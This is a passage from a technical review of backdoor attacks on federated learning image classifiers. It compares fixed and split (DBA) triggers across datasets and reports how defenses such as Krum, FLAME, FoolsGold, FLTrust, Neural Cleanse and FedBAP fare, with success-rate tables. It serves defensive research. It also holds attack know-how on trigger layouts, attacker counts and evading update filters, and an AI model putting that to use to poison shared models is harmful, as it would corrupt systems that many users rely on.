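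All the benchmark figures here come from the July 2025 version. Dao and colleagues later retitled the paper *BackFed: A Standardized and Efficient Benchmark Framework for Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* for ICLR 2026. The abstract of that version gives no success rates, but it states that most attacks need so much training time and computation that a server could hinder them by enforcing a time limit, which would be a bigger problem for optimized triggers than for a fixed patch.

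### Separating extra attackers from splitting

In a preprint of November 2026, Lian and colleagues tried to measure how much of DBA's reported advantage came from splitting the trigger and how much from having more attackers. They compared three arrangements:

- **A:** one attacker uses the complete trigger.
- **B:** four attackers all use the complete trigger. This is the fixed-pattern attack.
- **C:** four attackers each use one piece, as in DBA.

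All three used the same clients, data and sampling sequence. B and C also had the same number of malicious updates and poisoned images, so they differed only in what the attackers stamped on each image. The trigger was DBA's group of four bars in the top left corner.

In the main tests, the server sampled ten of 100 clients per round for 200 rounds, followed by 100 rounds of honest training. With four attackers, about 65% of rounds include none of them. The attackers didn't scale their updates. The table gives the average ASR over five random seeds. The MLPs are simple networks that don't process neighboring pixels together, the CNNs are small convolutional networks, and ResNet-18 and VGG-11 are larger ones. Fashion-MNIST contains small grayscale pictures of clothing.

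| Dataset and network | A, end of attack | B, end of attack | C, end of attack | A, 100 rounds later | B, 100 rounds later | C, 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 86.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 81.6% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| MNIST, CNN | 41.5% | 92.0% | 36.0% | 18.4% | 67.3% | 29.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, MLP | 63.9% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 62.3% | 96.1% | 98.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, CNN | 29.9% | 94.4% | 40.6% | 19.0% | 79.3% | 25.3% |
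| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5% | 87.0% | 86.4% | 17.2% | 53.2% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3% | 81.1% | 75.4% | 23.7% | 60.8% | 44.3% |

Adding attackers who used the complete trigger raised ASR in every seed of every configuration where Lian and colleagues measured it. The average gain ranged from 7.5 to 64.6 percentage points with four attackers and reached 83.4 percentage points with 14.

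Splitting had a much smaller effect on CIFAR-10. With ResNet-18, C was 0.6 points behind B when the attack ended. After 100 honest rounds it was 9.6 points behind, though it did not trail in every seed. With VGG-11 it was 16.5 points behind and trailed in all five seeds. Lian and colleagues point out that with only five seeds, the p-value is 0.0625 even when all five differences go in the same direction, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

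They also recreated DBA's single-shot attack on CIFAR-10, with scaled updates in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. After 100 honest rounds, four attackers with pieces of the trigger retained 8.5 points more ASR than one attacker who injected the complete trigger once, an advantage like the one Xie and colleagues reported. But four attackers with the complete trigger retained 22.8 points more than the single attacker, and one attacker who injected the complete trigger four times came within 6.1 points of those four. Most of the gain came from injecting more often, and splitting the trigger reduced the gain.

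Lian and colleagues kept their own optimizer settings for this test instead of using DBA's. They call this and their other follow-up tests exploratory because they added them after seeing the main results. They didn't test optimized triggers, so the preprint doesn't show how the fixed patch compares with A3FL or IBA.

### When splitting helped

The compact layout that Xie and colleagues chose worked poorly for split triggers on CIFAR-10. With that layout, C's ASR was 9.6 points below B's after 100 honest rounds. When Lian and colleagues moved the bars 8 pixels apart, it was 3.8 points above B's, and with one bar in each corner of the image it was 16.6 points above. Moving the bars from the compact layout to the corners raised C's ASR by 28.5 points and B's by only 2.3.

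With the bars in the corners, C also beat B in every seed with VGG-11, on a grayscale version of CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB traffic signs, although its lead on GTSRB was under three points. Lian and colleagues don't know whether the distance between the pieces or their position at the edge of the image matters. Xie and colleagues found that DBA did poorly with its bars in the corners. The preprint's small CNNs gave a similar result, with C about 63 points behind B when the attack ended, so the best layout seems to depend on the network and how long the attackers train.

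Training time also explains why C did so badly on the small CNNs with the compact layout. Lian and colleagues had each attacker make the smallest number of passes over its data that worked for B, which was two for these networks. With two passes, the models often failed to learn the split trigger. When both attacks got six passes, C led B after 100 honest rounds by an average of 8.7 points on MNIST and 4.9 on Fashion-MNIST, though on MNIST it ranged from 22 points behind to 21 ahead depending on the seed. The complete trigger still has a practical advantage here, because it worked with less training on each compromised device.

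Overlapping pieces did better than separate ones. When each of four attackers used two neighboring bars, the backdoor on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 lasted about as well as B's. Lian and colleagues also compared an FCBA-style split with 14 attackers who all used the complete trigger. After 100 honest rounds, the split was 9.1 points ahead on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 ahead on Fashion-MNIST. It was ahead in every seed, so FCBA's overlapping combinations do seem to help. But using 14 attackers instead of one, all with the complete trigger, had a much larger effect, adding 58.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 83.4 on Fashion-MNIST.

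### Why the split trigger did worse

Dao and colleagues blame the timing of the attackers' participation. In the multi-shot tests of Xie and colleagues, all the attackers took part in every attack round, so the server averaged the four pieces together each time. Under random sampling, the pieces usually arrive in different rounds. With four attackers among 100 clients and ten clients per round, the chance that all four attackers meet is

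(10 · 9 · 8 · 7) / (100 · 99 · 98 · 97) ≈ 0.000054

or about 1 round in 19,000. The benchmark had ten attackers on CIFAR-10, which makes it easier for the pieces to meet. If the ten divided four pieces as evenly as possible, all four pieces would appear together in about 1 round in 630, so a 300-round attack would probably never have such a round.

However, a split trigger doesn't seem to need rounds in which all the attackers take part. In the main tests of Lian and colleagues, the chance of even one such round in 200 was about 1%, and C still reached 86.4% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

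Their tests of individual pieces suggest why. The most effective single piece had a median of 86% of the complete trigger's ASR in models trained by C, compared with 19% in models trained by B. In 19 of C's 60 models, one piece alone reached an ASR of at least 80%, and no model needed all four. C's pieces therefore act more like separate triggers than like parts of one, and the model can learn each in a different round.

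The benchmark's results are also hard to explain by timing. In its single-shot tests, all the attackers sent their updates in the same round, and the split trigger still did worse. On FEMNIST, about 355 clients were malicious and 30 clients took part in each round. If the attackers divided four trigger pieces evenly among themselves, all four would appear together in about 7% of rounds, far more often than on CIFAR-10. Yet the split trigger did much worse on FEMNIST.

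Timing may still matter. Dao and colleagues say that DBA lasted longer and had a higher ASR when they made attackers participate as in the original DBA paper, but the July 2025 version gives no figures for this. When Lian and colleagues forced their attackers into every round, C's deficit on CIFAR-10 after 100 honest rounds shrank from 9.6 to 6.0 points with ResNet-18 and from 16.5 to 7.7 with VGG-11. But they also concentrated the same expected number of malicious updates in 20 rounds instead of 200, so the change may not be due to the attackers participating in the same rounds.

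Lian and colleagues put more weight on the number of trigger pixels in each image. An image poisoned by C carries only a quarter of the pattern. To test how much this matters, they had B's attackers stamp the complete trigger on a quarter as many images, which made the total number of trigger pixels about equal. On Fashion-MNIST with the small CNN, C then trailed B by 30 points at the end of the attack, down from 54. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, C was now 5.8 points ahead at the end of the attack and 1.5 points behind after 100 honest rounds.

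So part of B's lead comes from showing the network more of the trigger during training. This is a real advantage of the fixed pattern, because nothing forces an attacker to put only some of the trigger's pixels in each poisoned image. The attacker stamps the whole pattern at test time anyway, and nobody else sees the poisoned training images.

The same explanation applies to the benchmark, where each poisoned image in the split attack also carried only part of the patch. Its FEMNIST model was LeNet, a small convolutional network similar to those on which C often failed after two passes. The 0.2% on FEMNIST may therefore be the result of attackers training too briefly for a split trigger, though Lian and colleagues didn't test that dataset.

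## Defenses tested against the fixed trigger, 2017 to 2026

The server sees only the clients' updates, not the stamped images or false labels. Most defenses therefore check each update for an unusual size, direction, or distance from the others. A few instead test how a client's model behaves or repair the shared model after training.

The tests below assume that the server can see each client's update. Comparing individual updates doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that shows the server only the combined update.

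### What each defense looks at

Robust averaging replaces the plain average with a rule that limits how far a few extreme updates can shift the result. The median takes the middle value of each parameter across clients. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. RFA uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Krum (2017) keeps only the update that is closest to its nearest neighbors.

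In norm clipping, the server shrinks any update above a set length, regardless of its direction. Some versions then add random noise to weaken whatever remains of a backdoor. In robust learning rate (RLR), the server checks whether enough updates have the same sign for each parameter. If they don't, it moves that parameter in the opposite direction to the combined update.

Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold to defend against sybils, which are multiple accounts run by one attacker. They assumed that these accounts send similar updates, so FoolsGold gives less weight to updates whose directions match closely.

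Update filters discard suspicious updates before averaging:

- Multi-Krum scores updates as Krum does, but keeps several of them.
- FLAME clusters updates by direction and drops the outliers, then clips the rest and adds noise.
- DeepSight inspects each client's model for signs of a well-trained backdoor and clusters the models on what it finds.
- BackdoorIndicator plants a harmless task in the global model, using images unlike the training data. Training a model on another backdoor tends to preserve this task, so the server rejects models that still perform it well.

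FLTrust requires a small clean dataset on the server. The server computes its own update from this data, rescales the clients' updates to the same length, and gives more weight to those that point in a similar direction.

The server can apply Neural Cleanse to a finished model if it has clean images. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign other images to that class. An unusually small patch suggests a backdoor. The server then trains the model on correctly labeled images with that patch added.

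### Small updates and scaled updates

Dao and colleagues tested seven aggregation rules against the fixed patch on CIFAR-10. The table gives ASR30 for the multi-shot attack, in which randomly sampled attackers send unscaled updates, and for the single-shot attack, which uses model replacement.

| Defense | Multi-shot ASR30 | Single-shot ASR30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
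| RFA | 81.0% | 23.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100.0% |
| RLR | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |

Only Krum and RLR substantially weakened the multi-shot attack. They also worked on FEMNIST, where each cut ASR30 from 65.2% to 0.2%. The median reduced it to 26.4%, and clipping had almost no effect.

Most of the other defenses did far better against the single-shot attack, which relies on scaling up the malicious update. Scaling makes the update stand out, and clipping undoes it. An unscaled update from a client that poisons less than a third of its data looks much like an honest one, so the median and the trimmed mean have no extreme values to remove.

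Krum failed against scaled updates only on CIFAR-10. On FEMNIST, it held the single-shot attack to 0.6%. Dao and colleagues explain that the attackers' scaled updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, which led Krum to select one of them. This can happen, but scaling also increases the distances between the attackers' updates, so they would have to be nearly identical before scaling. The benchmark also doesn't report how many scaled updates Krum had to choose from.

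RLR's 11.3% makes the defense look more effective than it was, because the model's behavior was evidently unstable. The ASR reached 100% at some point in that run, and the backdoor had a lifespan of 97 rounds, so it was active for part of the honest training that followed the attack.

### Why some defenses did worse than none

RFA, the trimmed mean and FoolsGold all raised the multi-shot ASR30 by more than 20 points. Unequal server learning rates may partly explain this. Dao and colleagues didn't list which defenses used their standard rate of 0.1. Any defense that instead replaced the global model with the new aggregate had an effective rate of 1, which would make the model learn and forget the trigger faster.

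The CIFAR-10 results show that pattern. With the median, RFA, the trimmed mean or FoolsGold, ASR peaked between 91% and 99.6%, compared with 70.5% without a defense, but the backdoor lasted only 6 to 70 rounds after the attack instead of 263. The FEMNIST results fit less well, because RFA and FoolsGold raised both ASR and lifespan. The benchmark leaves these settings to its code configuration, so the learning-rate explanation is an inference from the results.

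Defenses can also increase the attackers' share of the average by discarding honest updates. This can happen when clients hold different kinds of data, because an honest update may then look more unusual than a lightly poisoned one.

### Why FoolsGold missed the colluders

Colluding clients that train on the same trigger and target label may still send updates that are too different for FoolsGold to catch. In the benchmark, each attacker held different data and left 44 of every 64 images clean, so much of its update reflected its own dataset. Dao and colleagues attributed the mixed results of Neurotoxin and Chameleon to such differences between colluders' updates.

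Random sampling also makes detection harder. With ten attackers among 100 clients and ten clients per round, about 60% of the rounds that contain any attacker contain only one, so FoolsGold has no second malicious update to match it with. If the honest updates resemble each other more than they resemble the attacker's, FoolsGold reduces the weight of the honest updates and leaves the attacker with more influence. The original design compares the updates each client has accumulated over many rounds, but a client that takes part in one round out of ten builds that record slowly.

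In the single-shot attack, ASR30 was still 100% on both datasets when several attackers sent their updates in the same round, so lone attackers can't explain the result. FoolsGold compares the directions of updates and ignores their length, so if it doesn't detect that the scaled updates are similar, nothing else in the method shortens them.

### Filters that rejected the wrong clients

Dao and colleagues also measured which clients the filters rejected. Precision is the share of a filter's rejected updates that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious updates it rejected. Both are calculated only from rounds with at least one attacker. The false alarm rate is the share of updates rejected in rounds without attackers. The first three columns are for the fixed patch on CIFAR-10, and the last two are for training without an attack.

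| Filter | Precision | Recall | ASR30 | False alarms | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 72.5% |
| FLAME | 4.1% | 11.5% | 84.2% | 39.3% | 72.6% |
| DeepSight | 6.7% | 10.4% | 68.2% | 25.6% | 73.7% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7% | 66.6% | 81.6% | 99.1% | 61.3% |

CIFAR-10 rounds with attackers had an average of about 1.5 malicious updates out of ten, so rejecting updates at random would give a precision of about 15%. FLAME, DeepSight and BackdoorIndicator all had lower precision than this. FLAME rejected roughly four updates per round, nearly all of them honest. BackdoorIndicator caught two-thirds of the malicious updates, but only by rejecting about nine in ten of all updates. Unsurprisingly, ASR was higher with these filters than without them.

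Multi-Krum did much better, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of attackers in each round, which a real server wouldn't know. This is also why it had no false alarms. Even with this number, it caught only 26.3% of the fixed-patch updates on FEMNIST. DeepSight caught 93.7% there, with a precision of 58.1%, so the ranking of the filters depends heavily on the dataset.

On CIFAR-10, most defenses were less effective against A3FL than against the fixed patch. However, BackdoorIndicator reduced A3FL's ASR30 to 17.2% and Krum reduced it to 31.9%, although Dao and colleagues write that optimized triggers defeat every filter. IBA's ASR30 was 100% under every defense they tested on CIFAR-10 except RLR, which reduced it to 60.8%.

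### What the defenses cost

The false alarm and clean accuracy figures appear in an appendix under a FEMNIST heading, but the tables don't name a dataset, and the figures fit CIFAR-10 better. BackdoorIndicator's precision and recall imply that it rejected about 97% of honest updates on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on FEMNIST; the table gives 99.1%. DeepSight's and FLDetector's figures also match CIFAR-10. The undefended model's accuracy of 74.8% is close to the 74.0% that Dao and colleagues report for their clean CIFAR-10 model.

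With no attack, training from scratch under each aggregation rule gave these accuracies:

| Aggregation rule | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 74.8% |
| Norm clipping | 73.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 70.8% |
| RFA | 68.9% |
| Krum | 68.2% |
| Median | 54.1% |
| RLR | 27.9% |
| FoolsGold | 10.2% |

If these are CIFAR-10 results, the FoolsGold model did no better than random guessing among ten classes. RLR's low ASR also looks much less useful, because few people would want to use the resulting model. Of the seven rules, only Krum stopped the multi-shot attack and left a reasonably accurate model. Every rule took less than 0.6 seconds per round, so computation time wasn't an obstacle.

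### Better results with four attackers

Lian and colleagues tested four defenses against four attackers who all used the complete trigger. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the attack success rate (ASR) without a defense was 87.0% at the end of the attack.

| Defense | ASR | Malicious updates accepted | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 5.2% | 84.5% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 63.5% | 86.5% |
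| FLAME | 27.7% | 21.8% | 81.5% |
| Clipping with noise | 71.5% | 100.0% | 86.6% |

In this test, Multi-Krum ran without the exact number of attackers and discarded two updates in every round, whether or not any were malicious. The setting still favored the defense, because with four attackers among 100 clients, more than two would be selected together in only about 0.3% of rounds.

FLTrust, which used 100 clean images on the server, accepted most of the malicious updates but kept the attack success rate (ASR) fairly low, presumably because it also scaled those updates down and gave them little weight. Dao and colleagues did not test FLTrust because they consider clean data on the server incompatible with the privacy that federated learning promises.

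On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with small convolutional networks, Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FLAME all reduced ASR to below 3%. Clipping with noise also worked on MNIST but left ASR at 66.2% on Fashion-MNIST.

Neither study supports the claim by Xie and colleagues that splitting the trigger makes the attack harder to detect. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Lian and colleagues, the three methods that can reject updates accepted the split attack's updates less often than the complete trigger's. In the benchmark, FLAME caught 35.6% of the split attack's updates and 11.5% of the fixed patch's. The split trigger also had a lower ASR than the fixed patch under FoolsGold and RFA, the two defenses in the original DBA tests.

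### Two very different results for FLAME

FLAME left the fixed trigger with an ASR of 84.2% in the benchmark and 27.7% in the four-attacker test. The two experiments differed in several ways:

- The benchmark had ten attackers among 100 clients, and the other test had four.
- Attackers in the benchmark stamped 20 of every 64 images, while those of Lian and colleagues stamped five.
- Lian and colleagues had attackers make six passes over their data and honest clients two. The benchmark paper doesn't give these numbers.
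- The benchmark's trigger was a solid 5×5 patch, and the other was a group of four thin bars.
- Dao and colleagues trained the model with each defense for 300 rounds before the attack. Lian and colleagues describe no such warm-up, and their model started with a higher clean accuracy, about 83% instead of 74%.
- The benchmark averages ASR over 30 rounds, while the other figure is from the end of the attack.

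The smaller amount of poison probably contributed to the lower ASR. But it can't easily explain why FLAME rejected 78% of malicious updates in one study and 11.5% in the other, since less poison should make an update harder to spot. The six training passes are a more plausible reason, because they move a malicious client's model further from the honest ones.

The code could also matter. ResNet-18 keeps running averages of the signals inside the network, and Lian and colleagues at first passed these through the defenses along with the trained parameters. All 20 of their CIFAR-10 runs with FLAME broke down within eight rounds. They then excluded the averages from the defense calculations and repeated the tests. This correction lowered ASR under Multi-Krum but raised it under FLTrust. Dao and colleagues don't describe how they handled these averages, but they warn that FLAME's clustering is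 sensitive to its settings.

A third set of results, closer to the benchmark, comes from *FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested the fixed trigger from *BadNets* on CIFAR-10 with ten malicious clients among 100, presumably all using the same pattern. Average ASR over the last 20 rounds was 97.9% without a defense and 93.4% with FLAME. It was 56.1% with Multi-Krum and 88.6% with FLTrust, both far above the figures from the four-attacker test. This suggests that the stronger results of Lian and colleagues depend partly on having few attackers, though no study has varied only that number in their setup.

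Krum again stopped the fixed trigger, with an average ASR of 1.3%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.8% to 44.0%, a much larger drop than in the benchmark. Krum keeps one client's update per round and discards the other nine, and the accuracy loss is likely to be worse when clients' data differ more.

### Repairing the model afterwards

Lian and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor from finished CIFAR-10 models, using the same 100 clean images as FLTrust. With ResNet-18 and the compact trigger, Neural Cleanse reduced ASR from 87.0% to 20.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.7% to 79.2%. With VGG-11, ASR fell from 81.1% to 27.7% and accuracy from 82.4% to 72.8%.

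Most of the accuracy loss on ResNet-18 probably comes from training on only 100 images. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images lowered accuracy by about five points and left the attack success rate at 86.0%. Fine-pruning, which first removes parts of the network that respond weakly to clean images, did no better.

Neural Cleanse worked less well when the four bars were in the corners of the image. After the repair, the complete trigger kept an ASR of 35.4% and the split trigger kept 58.4%. The split trigger's ASR was higher in every seed, by 13 to 48 points, although its average lead before the repair was only seven points. A patch search that favors small, compact patterns may have trouble with widely spaced pieces, but Lian and colleagues leave the cause open. They had also worried that the repair might remove the complete trigger and leave a single piece working, but this didn't happen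 in any model.

### Training clients to ignore the trigger

FedBAP, Yan and colleagues' defense, applies the idea behind Neural Cleanse during training. Clients search for the smallest region of the image that can switch the model's answer to another class, and the server averages their results into one shared region. Each client then fills that region with a pattern that disturbs the model's internal features as much as possible, and trains on the stamped images with their correct labels. The server strengthens this training when its effect starts to weaken.

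On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, FedBAP reduced the fixed trigger's average ASR from 97.9% to 1.6% and raised clean accuracy from 85.8% to 90.0%. Yan and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the extra training, which makes the model more robust to perturbed images. ASR stayed below 3% even when 40% of clients were malicious. FLIP, an earlier defense in which clients also train against reconstructed triggers, reduced average ASR to 4.4% with no loss of accuracy.

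Krum reached a slightly lower ASR in the same test, but only FedBAP and FLIP kept ASR below 5% without reducing clean accuracy. This approach works well against a fixed trigger because the pattern stays in one place and clients have time to find it. However, the FedBAP figures come from its own developers, and the method depends on the server adjusting the training strength correctly. When they switched off that adjustment, average ASR rose to 97.3%. The method also requires extra work from every client, including a search over all the classes.

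Other recent defense papers report less about this attack. AlignIns (2025), which checks the direction of updates, included DBA in its tests, but Lian and colleagues found no complete-trigger attack in the paper with the same number of attackers. Of the eleven defense papers they examined that used DBA, only three had a setup that included such an attack, and none of the three presented it as a comparison with the split trigger.
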